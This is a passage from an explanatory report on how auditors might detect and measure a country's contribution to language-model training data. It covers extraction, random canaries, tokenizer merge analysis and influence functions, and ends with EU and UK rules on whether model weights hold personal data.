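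Claimants can reduce this problem by searching the web for each extracted passage and discarding famous quotations, copyright notices and other text with many copies. They can also run the same extraction procedure on a book that came out after training. When the researchers did this with a 2025 novel and Llama models, they found only its copyright notice and some popular quotes. Every other passage had a probability less than a trillionth of their threshold. If the claimant's remaining passages are long, unusual and spread throughout the work, stray quotations cannot easily explain them, although a complete pirated copy on another website still could.

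This is a serious problem for tracing a country's data, because models mostly memorise text that appears many times in training, and such text has usually spread abroad. An Irish poem on thousands of websites may be easy to extract, but the model could have learned it entirely from American sites. The Cork planning report, if it appeared on only one site, would be much better evidence of an Irish source, but probably nobody could extract it.

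An archive could look for its own transcription errors in text extracted from a model, because the model is unlikely to have learned those errors from another edition. Publishers have long planted errors to detect copying. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) mentions fictitious streets on maps and invented names in dictionaries.

### Drawing a canary at random

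A mapmaker's invented street is obvious evidence of copying when it appears on a competitor's map. Evidence from a language model is rarely that clear, so the data's owner needs a statistical test. The owner generates, say, 1,000 random strings, picks one at random to publish with the data, and keeps the other 999 secret. Once the model is released, the owner ranks all 1,000 strings by the probability the model assigns to each.

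If the model never trained on the data, its ranking can't depend on which string the owner drew, so the published string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. In general, its chance of ranking in the top *k* of *N* strings is at most *k*/*N*. A place in the top ten of 1,000 therefore gives a p-value of 1%.

This calculation holds for any model, including one that reacts oddly to certain strings, because the randomness comes from the owner's draw. The owner does not need unused articles, a reference model or knowledge of the developer's other data.

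Zhang and colleagues set two conditions: the owner must draw the canary at random from equally likely candidates, and publishing it must not influence what other people write. A meaningless string in a web page's code meets the second condition well, but an invented street name might not, since people could start discussing it online. The owner should also deposit the full list of candidates and the result of the draw with a notary before publishing the canary, so that the developer cannot later accuse them of picking whichever string ranked first.

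Repeated tests weaken the evidence here too. If fifty newspapers each plant their own canary and test a model that used none of them, the chance that at least one canary ranks first of 1,000 strings is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. To keep the overall risk of a false positive at 1 in 1,000, each newspaper would need to draw its canary from 50,000 strings and count only a first-place rank as a match.

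Drawing a canary from a longer list of possible values allows stronger proof, but it does not make the canary easier to detect. A random nine-digit number has a billion possible values, yet a model trained on it once among trillions of tokens will probably not rank it much higher than chance. Detection depends mainly on how often the canary appears, how long it is and how large the model is.

### How many copies it takes

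Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, proposed adding the same random string to every document in a collection. To see whether this would work on a large model, they used Stack Exchange posts already in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights. These posts often contain hashes, which look like random characters. For each hash, the team checked whether BLOOM assigned it a higher probability than freshly generated strings of the same kind.

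Meeus and colleagues tested copyright traps by inserting made-up passages into thousands of books, repeating each passage many times within a single book. They then trained CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion weights, from scratch on a dataset that included these books.

Watermarked rewordings spread the mark across ordinary sentences, so no single string has to appear many times. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, had a language model reword each text several times, each time with a different secret key that made it slightly favour certain words. The owner publishes one version of each text, keeps the others private, and later tests whether the suspect model, on average, assigns higher probability to the published versions than to the private ones.

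A machine should write all the versions, because language models tend to assign higher probability to machine-written text, and comparing a human original with machine rewordings could therefore produce a false signal. The team found that a simple classifier could usually tell originals from rewordings by their words alone, but it did no better than chance at telling apart rewordings with different keys.

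*SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) proposes five more kinds of mark, including rare words and distinctive phrases. Weinberg did not train a model on any of them. His results come from 36,000 simulated trials in which he set the signal strength using earlier research, so they show what would happen if those assumptions were right.

| Mark | Model | Copies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string (Wei and colleagues) | BLOOM, 176 billion weights | About 90 | Reliable detection at a false-positive rate below 5% |
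| Some 128-character strings (same study) | BLOOM | As few as 12 | Very strong detection |
| Trap of 100 tokens (Meeus and colleagues) | CroissantLLM, 1.3 billion weights | 1,000 | AUC of 0.748 |
| Trap of 100 tokens (same study) | CroissantLLM | 100 | AUC of 0.639 |
| Trap of 25 tokens (same study) | CroissantLLM | 1,000 | AUC of 0.557, close to chance |
| Watermarked rewordings (Rastogi and colleagues) | Pythia, 1 billion weights | One of each text | p-values of 0.0007 or lower for four collections |
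| Canaries of five kinds (Weinberg) | None, simulation only | In 0.1% to 10% of documents | 33% to 78% detected at a 5% false-positive rate |

Model size probably explains much of the large gap between BLOOM and CroissantLLM, since larger models memorise more. CroissantLLM was also trained on its data twice, so a trap with 1,000 copies appeared about 2,000 times. The CroissantLLM results are AUCs, but an owner who draws the trap at random can get a p-value by ranking it against the unused traps.

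The figure of 90 copies is only a rough guide. BLOOM trained on about 366 billion tokens, and some recent models have trained on 40 times as much. Wei and colleagues found in smaller experiments that marks become weaker as the training data grows, but stay strong if the model grows too. Spreading the copies across documents also makes a mark easier to detect. Two long hashes that occurred many times were hard to detect because most of their copies were in the same document.

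The rewordings look the most efficient, but that experiment trained an existing model on only 6.7 billion more tokens, so the signal might be weaker in a full training run. The false-positive checks were reassuring, with p-values from 0.21 to 0.55 on a Pythia model that had not trained on the texts. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (2026) instead checks for false positives by running its test on a twin model trained on the same data without the marks.

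Most of these tests require token probabilities, but some newer ones need only a model's output text. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) uses a secret, randomly chosen set of word pairs as its mark. If the suspect model never trained on the marked data, the words in those pairs should appear together in its output no more often than the words in other candidate pairs. The random choice of pairs again limits the false-positive rate. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) also uses only outputs, but it tests for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. A mark makes up much more of a fine-tuning dataset than it would of a web crawl.

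### What a country could plant

A national press association is well placed to use these methods because it publishes a lot and other sites copy its reports. If an Irish association sent out 200 reports a day and added the same long random string to each one, it would publish 90 copies in half a day. If a developer's data included only one report in ten, getting 90 copies into the data would take about 900 marked reports, or less than five days. Today's training sets are much larger, so it would be safer to continue for months.

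The string need not bother readers, because it can be hidden in a web page's code. Meeus and colleagues hid one this way and confirmed that a crawler of the kind Common Crawl uses collected it. Rewording every report by machine would be harder to justify in news, where a small change can alter the meaning or misquote someone.

Developers may already have copies of everything a national archive has put online, so the archive can mark only new releases. It also should not alter historical documents. It could put the string in each document's catalogue entry or on the page around the document, but a developer that kept only the document would lose the mark. Wei and colleagues suggest that a public trust managing openly available data could use marks in a similar way to find out which models trained on it.

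A hit would show that the model had trained on text that originally came from the association or archive. It would not show which website the developer took the text from, where it was copied or where the people in the reports live. If a news site in Boston republished the Cork report with its mark, the developer could have collected it without visiting an Irish website. The hit would disprove a claim that the model used no text written in Ireland, but not a claim that the developer avoided Irish websites. Under copyright law, the evidence might point to a copy made in the United States.

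The association could learn more by using a different canary for each channel, such as its own website, its Irish subscribers and its foreign subscribers. If only the foreign subscribers' canary ranked first, the developer probably got the reports from a foreign subscriber or from someone who copied a foreign subscriber's version. But an Irish subscriber's page can also end up on a foreign site, so the canary shows only which channel the reports first went through.

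A miss doesn't show whether the developer used the data, because the mark may have appeared too rarely or the model may have been too small to retain it. Extraction has the same weakness. Pythia 12B was trained on Books3, which includes the Harry Potter book, yet the researchers could extract only 0.4% of the book from it, counting passages the model had at least a 1% chance of producing. The figure for Llama 3.1 70B was 91%. A developer that wants to avoid detection can also weaken planted marks, as *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) acknowledges. So if the association's canary ranks 400th of 1,000, the developer may have used none of the association's reports or all of them.

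## Measuring how much a country's data contributed

A canary or an extracted passage can show that a developer used Irish text, but not how much of it, or whether the model would be different without it. Those are separate questions. Suppose a training set contains a million Irish weather forecasts and one report on a planning dispute in Cork. The forecasts make up nearly all of the Irish text, but leaving out half of them would change the model very little because they are so alike. Leaving out the report could remove the only source for the names in it.

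A developer with good records can count how much of the training data came from a country, and outsiders can try to estimate that share from the tokenizer or the model's answers. The data's effect on the model is harder to establish because it requires a comparison with the model the developer would have built without that data. Even the developer has to estimate the effect or pay for retraining.

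### The mix of languages behind a tokenizer

A tokenizer is software that cuts text into tokens. Developers often publish it even when they keep the model secret, so that customers can estimate what their prompts will cost. Most tokenizers come from a procedure called byte-pair encoding. It starts with a sample of text split into bytes, which in English are single letters and punctuation marks. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens, merges the most frequent pair into a new token throughout the sample, and counts again. Tens of thousands of rounds produce an ordered list of merges. For example, "t" and "h" might merge early, and "th" and "e" soon afterwards.

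*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2024) shows how to infer the mix of languages in the sample from this list. The method uses the fact that each merged pair must have been the most frequent one at that step.

Suppose the sample contained only English and Irish, and English made up a share *a* of it. To use invented numbers, say "th" occurs 30 times per 1,000 characters in English and 4 times in Irish, while "ch" occurs 6 times in English and 20 times in Irish. If "th" merged first, then

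30*a* + 4(1 − *a*) ≥ 6*a* + 20(1 − *a*),

so the sample was at least 40% English. Suppose "ch" merged next, ahead of "ou", which occurs 14 times in English and 4 times in Irish. Then

6*a* + 20(1 − *a*) ≥ 14*a* + 4(1 − *a*),

so the sample was at most 67% English. A real list has tens of thousands of merges, and each one beat every other possible pair, which narrows the range much further. The auditor has to count pairs in their own samples of each language, so some of the inequalities will conflict. The method picks the shares that violate them least.

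Hayase and colleagues tested this on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures, 100 for each setting. Converted from their mean squared errors into percentage points, the typical errors were:

| Mixture | Auditor's samples | Typical error | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 languages | Same web crawl | 0.015 | 12 |
| 112 languages | Same web crawl | 0.014 | 1.2 |
| 10 languages | Wikipedia instead of the crawl | 1.7 | 12 |
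| 5 kinds of English text | Same sources | 1.3 | 20 |

An auditor rarely knows which texts the developer used, so the result with Wikipedia samples is a better guide to practice. The result for English text matters most for tracing countries. Books, web pages and scientific papers in English share much of their vocabulary, which makes them harder to tell apart than different languages, and Irish and British newspapers have even more in common.

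A more recent method reduces the error when the auditor's samples don't match the developer's. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common each token was from its position in the vocabulary, using a pattern found in tokenizers with known training text. In a test with four languages, the estimates were off by about 3% of the true share on average, compared with 9% for the 2024 method. In a test on the tokenizer of SmolLM, a small open model with published training data, the estimated shares of three data sources had an error of about 6%, compared with 9% for the older method. OpenAI, Qwen and DeepSeek publish their vocabularies but not their training text, so outsiders can't check the estimates for their models.

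### Why the result is a language share

The 2024 method estimated that 39% of the sample for the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o was in languages other than English, up from 3.2% for GPT-3.5. French made up 2.9%, and Russian and Spanish 2.8% each. These shares include all text in a language, whichever country it came from. The figure for the Irish language would come closer to measuring text from Ireland, but it would miss most of the country's newspapers, which are in English.

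The estimate also describes the text used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the model's training data. Llama 3's tokenizer has 100,000 merges copied from GPT-3.5's and 27,744 new ones. Hayase and colleagues estimated that 48.5% of the text used to learn the new merges was non-English, whereas Meta had said only that non-English text made up more than 5% of the model's training data. Other developers reuse an entire tokenizer, as OLMo and Pythia did with that of an older model, GPT-NeoX. An auditor analysing OLMo's merge list would therefore be estimating the mix of text used to train GPT-NeoX's tokenizer.

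Even a developer's planned data mix can differ from what the model trains on. Training software packs documents into chunks of fixed length and may discard what doesn't fit. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which packing discarded 30% to 44% of the text, unevenly across languages. Depending on the tokenizer, the share of Chinese was up to 38% above its planned level, and the share of Tamil was up to 41% below.

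A tokenizer can provide some evidence of whether a particular collection was in the sample used to train it. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) looks for tokens that are common in the collection but rare elsewhere. If a Cork archive repeats an unusual place name thousands of times, and the name has its own token, the archive may have been in the sample. But this is a membership test, so it doesn't measure the archive's share of the sample.

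In another method, described in the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), the auditor has the model generate text, measures the mix of subjects or sources in it, and uses the result to calculate the training mix. The calculation requires assumptions about how the training mix affects the model's performance, and these are hard to check for a closed model.

### Clues in a model's answers

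Questions about countries seem a more direct way to measure their presence in the data. An early study, *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2023), measured the probability that models gave to sentences such as "I live in Canada". GPT-2 rated this sentence nine times as likely as "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. In every model tested, Nigeria, Pakistan, Uganda, Madagascar and Eswatini got less than a third of the probability that their English-speaking populations would justify. The probabilities closely followed how often the training text mentioned each country.

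But mentions of a country, like place names in a single document, show what a text is about, not where it came from. A blog post from Lagos about a family dinner may never name Nigeria.

Another approach is to measure how well a model predicts writing from each place. Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, collected English tweets from 927 places and matched the samples on 250 common words. Models predicted tweets from the United States and the United Kingdom well, and those from South and Southeast Asia badly. These differences don't reliably show where the training data came from, because the pattern was almost the same for two model families trained on different data, Meta's OPT (English) and BLOOM (46 languages). BLOOM also predicted English tweets from Mongolia better than those from Australia,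 though Mongolia is unlikely to have supplied more of its training text. A model can predict a country's writing well because it trained on similar text from elsewhere, just as the OLMo model gave higher probabilities to scientific papers it had never trained on.

Factual questions have the same problem. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about population and health statistics. Each question had versions for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria. In English, the models answered about 50% of the British and American questions correctly but only 20% of the Nigerian ones. Asking about Nigeria in Yorùbá lowered average accuracy by another 9 points. Letting the models answer in English didn't help much, so the main problem was missing knowledge rather than poor Yorùbá.

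The 30-point deficit is good evidence that these models lack Nigerian statistics. It is much weaker evidence about the amount of Nigerian training data, for three reasons:

- 81 of the Nigerian answers came from one survey report, so a model could fail most of the test for lack of a single document.
- The United States has far more text online than the United Kingdom, but the models' average scores for the two countries were within about one point of each other in every language.
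- The result depends on the subject. When the team extended the test to all 54 African countries, its best model scored 26% on statistics, 96% on culture and 98% on politics.

An auditor who asked only about politics might conclude that African data was plentiful.

The developer's own country is not a reliable clue either. The three American models in the Nigerian study scored 1 point higher, 8 points lower and 7 points higher on American questions than on British ones. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, September 2026) compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model with the answers people in those countries had given to the World Values Survey. Each model matched respondents from another country better than those from its own. The worst match in the study was between the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, and Chinese respondents. This doesn't show that Qwen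 trained on little Chinese text, since later training can change the opinions a model expresses.

A model can also make distinctions internally that don't show in its answers. In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) could tell from a small model's internal activity whether they had asked it to write as a British or a Chinese academic, although the finished texts showed no significant difference. Their method doesn't measure how much British or Chinese text the model trained on either.

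### Translated, synthetic and distilled text

Estimates based on a model's tokenizer or answers assume that a text's language and subject indicate its source. Translation can make that assumption wrong. Japanese patents translated into English add to the English share of a training set, though the model may learn facts from them that only Japanese inventors had published. If a developer translates American textbooks into Irish, the Irish-language share rises without any text from Ireland.

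A country's data can influence a model through distillation on synthetic text, even if its share of the model's training data is zero. For example, a model trained on Irish newspapers might write all of a new model's training data. The new model may then do well on a test of Irish history that it would have failed if the older model had never trained on the newspapers.

A probe can also miss an Irish source. If the older model leaves out names and dates when it rewrites a news report, the new model may fail a test about the report even though most of its training text derives from it.

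### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence compares two trained models. Let *D* be the whole training set, *S* the part from Ireland, and *F* a measure of what the model can do, such as the percentage of questions about Ireland it answers correctly. The influence of the Irish data is

*F*(model trained on *D*) − *F*(model trained on *D* without *S*).

The measured contribution depends on the choice of *F*. Irish data might have a large influence on a model's answers about Cork and none on its answers about French grammar. The contribution also depends on whether the developer would have replaced the missing text with something else or trained for less time. Because training starts from random weights, two models trained on the same data can give different answers, so a careful comparison averages several training runs for each dataset.

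An influence function estimates the effect of leaving out one document without retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. It uses the loss, written *L*, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a training document *z* and a test text *q*, the score is

*I*(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

Here ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient for the training document, a list with one number for each weight. Each number is the rate at which the loss on *z* would change if its weight increased slightly. ∇*L*(*q*) is the same kind of list for the test text. If the two lists are similar, adjustments that help the model predict *z* also help it predict *q*.

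*H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. If changing a combination of weights would make the model much worse on the rest of the data, one document can't have moved that combination far, and multiplying by the inverse of *H* reduces the combination's effect on the score. The superscript T means the calculation ends by multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

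Dividing the score by the number of training documents estimates how much the loss on *q* would have risen if the developer had left out *z*. Suppose a model has a single weight, the gradients are 3 for *z* and 2 for *q*, and *H* is 4. The score is 2 × 3 / 4 = 1.5. With 1,000 training documents, leaving out *z* would raise the loss on *q* by about 0.0015. A negative score means the model would predict *q* better without *z*.

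The formula works well only under conditions that language models usually don't meet. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula assumes training ended at a true minimum of the loss, where any small change to the weights would raise the average loss. Developers rarely train that long, and the usual corrections change what the formula estimates. The formula also only approximates the effect of very small changes to the data, and removing a whole country's data may be a large change.

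Size is another obstacle. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) calculate in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* that storing one document's gradient for a model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes. The Hessian would have 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns.

### Cheaper approximations

To build a datamodel, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record how each one behaves, and fit an equation that predicts the behaviour from which documents were in the subset. This measures real differences between trained models, but it takes too many training runs to be practical for large models.

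TRAK, introduced in 2023, keeps the formula but uses random projection to compress each gradient into a much shorter list, which also makes the Hessian much smaller. K-FAC instead approximates the Hessian one layer at a time, and EK-FAC refines that approximation.

Recent work has focused on reducing storage, because an auditor who saves the compressed gradients can reuse them for every new question. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) replaced each compressed gradient with a simpler approximation that takes up less space. In a test with 233,000 training examples, scoring 1,000 queries took 7 seconds instead of 211. The method was also applied to a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million training examples. Heo and colleagues went further and stored little more than the sign, plus or minus, of each number in the compressed gradient. This took less than 16 kilobytes per example for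 OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights. For those large models, they checked that the scores agreed with uncompressed influence scores, which may themselves be wrong, but did not check them against the results of retraining.

These large-model results cover examples used for fine-tuning, a small late stage of training. The main stage can use 15 trillion tokens, or 15 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. Storing 16 kilobytes of gradients per document would take about 240 terabytes. A large company could afford that storage, but it would also have to run the model over all the documents again to compute the gradients.

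To score a country, someone has to decide which documents belong to it and then combine their scores. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) averages the scores of all of a source's documents. It treats this average as a supplement to a more direct test, which is to train a small model with and without the source. A regulator could order the same test for a country's data. This would cost much less than retraining the commercial model, but a small model may depend on the country's data more or less than a large one does.

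### How the estimates compare with retraining

The usual measure of an influence method's accuracy is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain the model on random subsets of the data and measure how each new model behaves on a test text. They also add up the method's influence scores for the documents in each subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the models' measured behaviour. A score of 1 means that the method put the subsets in the right order.

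Researchers can also delete the documents that a method ranks highest, retrain the model, and measure how much worse it gets. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) did this on a benchmark of factual questions. After the largest deletion, accuracy dropped by 8% with standard TRAK and 30% with standard EK-FAC. With the paper's improved versions, the drops were 40% and 46%, so these versions were much better at finding documents that mattered.

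They also tested whether the methods could find the source of a fact. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so that it could only have learned them from documents they had written. When one document taught each fact, standard TRAK found it about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents taught each fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. This is a serious weakness for tracing national news, because many outlets report the same story in different words.

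Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to how the loss treats words the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives the right word a probability *p*, the standard gradient includes a factor of 1 − *p*. At 99% confidence, the word that states the fact keeps only 1% of its weight. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document added 35 to 72 percentage points to the share of correct documents that each of six methods found. The main set of attribution runs took about 2,400 GPU-hours, equivalent to 100 days on one chip.

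Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on small models trained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. To see what taught a model that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, they deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. They did this for every fact the full model had learned. On facts with enough support in the training text, accuracy fell only 3.2 points from 20.5% for a model trained on Wikipedia, and 3.7 points from 18.8% for one trained on a broader collection. The models probably got many of the remaining answers from indirect clues, although the filter may also have missed some sentences.

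For facts that a model lost, the researchers checked the ten sentences that each method ranked as most influential. At best, 35% of these sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. In the Wikipedia model, two thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one half, such as Paris but not France. Some of these may have helped the model, but an auditor could easily credit the wrong source, and the researchers warn of unfair compensation and blame. The experiments took 1,730 hours on graphics chips, including failed runs.

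No method is best for every purpose. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites the DATE-LM benchmark, in which the best-performing method depended on whether the task was to select training data, filter toxic text or trace facts. An auditor should therefore test a method on the kind of question at issue before relying on its scores.

### Matching text is a different task

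Some tools link a model's answer to training documents without estimating how much those documents influenced it. OLMoTrace searches the training data of the OLMo models for long passages that match an answer word for word. The user can then read the documents and see where they came from.

A match shows that the wording was in the training data, but not that the model would have answered differently without it. Suppose a model writes that "the council refused planning permission because of the risk of flooding". The search may find the sentence in an Irish newspaper, but the model might have written it anyway after training on thousands of similar British reports. The search may also miss an Irish report that the model learned a fact from, if the model states the fact in different words.

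Matching can still find candidate documents well. In the test with invented facts, Yu and colleagues also tried BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. It was better than most gradient methods at finding the right documents because the invented facts had distinctive names. An auditor could run such a search, then retrain a small model without the documents it found. Counting the matches from each country would show where the wording appears, but not how much each country's copies changed the model.

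### Two countries with the same facts

Suppose Irish and British newspapers report the same facts about a ferry between Dublin and Holyhead in Wales. An auditor trains four models that differ only in which of these newspapers they include, and asks each one 100 questions about the ferry:

| Newspapers in the training data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Irish and British | 90 |
| British only | 90 |
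| Irish only | 90 |
| Neither | 10 |

Leaving out either the Irish or the British newspapers changes nothing, but leaving out both makes the model give 80 fewer correct answers. If each country's regulator tested only that country's newspapers, both would conclude that their country's data had no influence.

Adding up influence scores would give the same wrong answer. A method that correctly estimated the effect of leaving out each country's newspapers alone would give both countries a score of zero. The scores would add up to zero, but the true effect of leaving out both countries' newspapers is 80.

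In other cases, the separate effects add up to too much. Suppose the facts appear only in Irish-language reports from Ireland, and the model can use them only because it also trained on an Irish–English dictionary from Britain. Leaving out either source eliminates all 80 answers, so the separate effects add up to 160.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, always produces shares that add up to the total. It adds the countries' data one country at a time, records how much each one improves the result, and averages those improvements over every possible order. In the ferry example, whichever country comes first adds 80 correct answers and the other adds none, so each gets 40.

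But the result depends on how the auditor groups the data. If English, Scottish and Welsh newspapers all carry the facts and the auditor counts them separately, there are four sources with 20 answers each. Ireland's share falls from 40 to 20, although the training data and the model are exactly the same. Dividing by the number of articles gives yet another result, for example if the British newspapers published nine articles for every Irish one:

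| Rule | Ireland | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from leaving out only that country | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from adding that country to neither | 80 | 80 |
| Shapley value, two countries | 40 | 40 |
| Shapley value, British newspapers split into three | 20 | 60 |
| Share of articles | 8 | 72 |

The auditor already knows exactly how all four models perform, so more data or better computers would not settle which row is right. The claim that Irish data "shaped" the model is false here if it means that the model would be worse without that data, but true if it means that the data would have been enough to teach the facts. Before the auditor can calculate a percentage for Ireland, someone also has to choose a rule for sharing credit and decide which sources to count together.

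## Whether model weights hold personal data

Even if a privacy regulator knows that the Cork planning report was in a model's training data and how much it changed the model, the regulator may still have to decide whether the finished weights are personal data. If they are, anyone who stores or shares the weights may owe duties under the GDPR to the residents named in the report, such as having a legal basis for using their data and responding to requests to erase it. If the weights are not personal data, the GDPR would not restrict anyone who only copied them, but the developer would still be accountable for how it collected the report and for what its chatbot says about the residents.

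### Personal data and anonymity

Under Article 4(1) of the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to an identified or identifiable person. It can identify someone without naming them. For example, neighbours may recognise "the man with three greyhounds who objected to the flats". The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, which is information that does not relate to anyone identifiable.

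Whether someone is identifiable depends on the methods that the holder or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them. In *Breyer* (2016), a case about website visitors' IP addresses, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a method does not count if it is illegal or takes so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant. Data are therefore anonymous only if the risk of identification is very low, though it need not be zero.

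Personal data is harder to identify in a model than in a spreadsheet with a row for each person. A model's weights are billions of numbers, none of which refers to anyone by itself.

### The argument that models store no personal data

In July 2024, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information took the view that large language models do not store personal data. Its *Discussion Paper: Large Language Models and Personal Data* starts with how text is split into tokens. A tokenizer might split the name Siobhán Twomey into "Si", "ob", "hán", "Two" and "mey", fragments that also occur in many other words. Training adjusts weights that describe how tokens relate to one another across the whole training set. It does not store these fragments under her name or keep the sentence that mentioned her.

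The authority contrasted this with identifiers that the Court of Justice had treated as personal data, such as network addresses and vehicle identification numbers. Each of those points to one user or one car, and someone with the right records can look up the person behind it. Token fragments and weights do not point to a person in this way. A chatbot that gives a correct fact about Ms Twomey has assembled it from probabilities, and the same process could have produced a false one. The authority knew that researchers had extracted training data from models, but it doubted that such attacks were reasonably likely to be used to identify people.

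On this view, Ms Twomey can assert her rights over what people type into a chatbot and what it answers, but not over the model. A company may also lawfully use a model even if its developer broke the law in training it. The approach is appealing in practice because the harm to people usually comes from a chatbot's answers, which a company can filter much more easily than it can change the weights.

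The point about tokens is weak. Every text file is stored as numbers, and cutting a text into numbered fragments loses nothing if software can put them back in order. The claim that training discards the sentences is stronger. It is true of most sentences but not all, since researchers got Llama 3.1 70B to generate almost an entire Harry Potter book.

Personal details also take up little room. A ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits of information. At the estimated capacity of 3.6 bits per weight, storing one takes about nine weights. A model with 8 billion weights could in principle hold more than 800 million such numbers if it stored nothing else.

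Hamburg was right that a correct answer does not prove memorisation. A model can guess from her name that Siobhán Twomey is an Irish woman without having trained on any text about her. This is a reason to examine the evidence about each model, but it does not show that no model holds personal data.

### The European Data Protection Board's test

Two months after the Hamburg paper, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, for a common position. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB concluded that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, or weights, even if the developer never intended the model to reveal it. A model trained on personal data may still be anonymous, so authorities have to judge each model separately.

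A model is clearly not anonymous if it was fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate her voice, or designed to answer questions about specific people with personal data from its training set.

For any other model, two risks must both be insignificant for every person in the training data:

- that someone extracts that person's data directly from the model
- that queries to the model produce such data, whether or not the user was looking for it

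The second would cover a user who asks a chatbot how to object to a planning application and receives a sample letter with a real resident's address on it.

The EDPB tells authorities to consider direct access to the model as well as access through a chatbot, because someone who has the weights can bypass the chatbot's safeguards. Authorities may also require tougher testing for a public model than for one that only a company's employees can use.

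It is up to the developer to demonstrate anonymity. The Board lists evidence that an authority can ask for, none of it conclusive by itself:

| Evidence | What it helps to show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of sources and filtering | How much personal data went into training | Details that the filters missed |
| Training methods that limit memorisation | How much the model is likely to retain from one record | People who appear in many records |
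| Amount of training data relative to the number of weights | The average room for each document | Repeated text, which can take up far more |
| Output filters | What a chatbot's users are likely to see | What someone with the weights can extract |
| Results of attacks on the model | Resistance to those attacks | Other attacks, including future ones |
| Audits, code reviews and impact assessments | Whether the developer carried out its plans | What the weights actually retain |

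Good documentation should also include the sources' web addresses and a record of who tested the model, when and how. A developer with this documentation could answer many questions about a country's data as well.

If the authority cannot confirm from all this that the developer's measures worked, it can find that the developer failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. It does not have to extract anyone's data first. This makes the opinion much easier to enforce than a rule requiring the authority to prove what the weights contain.

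If the authority finds that a developer broke the law by training on the Cork report, the consequences for the finished model depend, according to the EDPB, on who is using it and whether it still holds personal data.

If a model holds personal data and the company that trained it unlawfully also puts it into service, the data protection authority has to decide whether the unlawful training makes that use unlawful too. Many developers rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires them to weigh their interests against those of the people whose data they used. Unlawful training counts against the developer in that assessment.

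A company that deploys another company's model must have made an appropriate check of the model's history. For example, it should check whether the data came from a leak, or whether a court or regulator has already found a violation. The check should be more thorough if the use is riskier for the people in the data. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare that they comply with EU data protection law, but the Board does not treat that declaration as conclusive.

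If the developer made the model anonymous before anyone put it into service, the GDPR would not apply to running the model, and the unlawful training would not make its later use unlawful. The authority could still act against the training itself, and could go as far as ordering the model to be erased.

Showing that data influenced a model can have different legal consequences from showing that the model's weights retain personal data. For example, Irish articles might greatly improve a model's answers about Ireland without leaving information about any identifiable person in the weights. Proof that the articles shaped the model would then help a regulator challenge the training, but it would not bring the finished weights under the GDPR.

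National authorities are supposed to take the "utmost account" of the opinion. Courts are free to disagree with it.

### What national regulators expect

France's regulator, the CNIL, turned the opinion into instructions for developers in July 2025. A developer that trains on personal data should analyse whether its model is anonymous, usually by attacking it, and document the result. The CNIL also accepts that a system built on a non-anonymous model may fall outside the GDPR if users cannot access the weights and if tested safeguards make it very unlikely that users will obtain personal data.

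The UK has its own version of the GDPR, so the EDPB's opinion does not bind its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), now formally the Information Commission. In October 2026 the ICO announced that ten developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO had chosen 11 companies for supervision, partly because they used higher-risk training data. The ICO paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's chatbot Grok.

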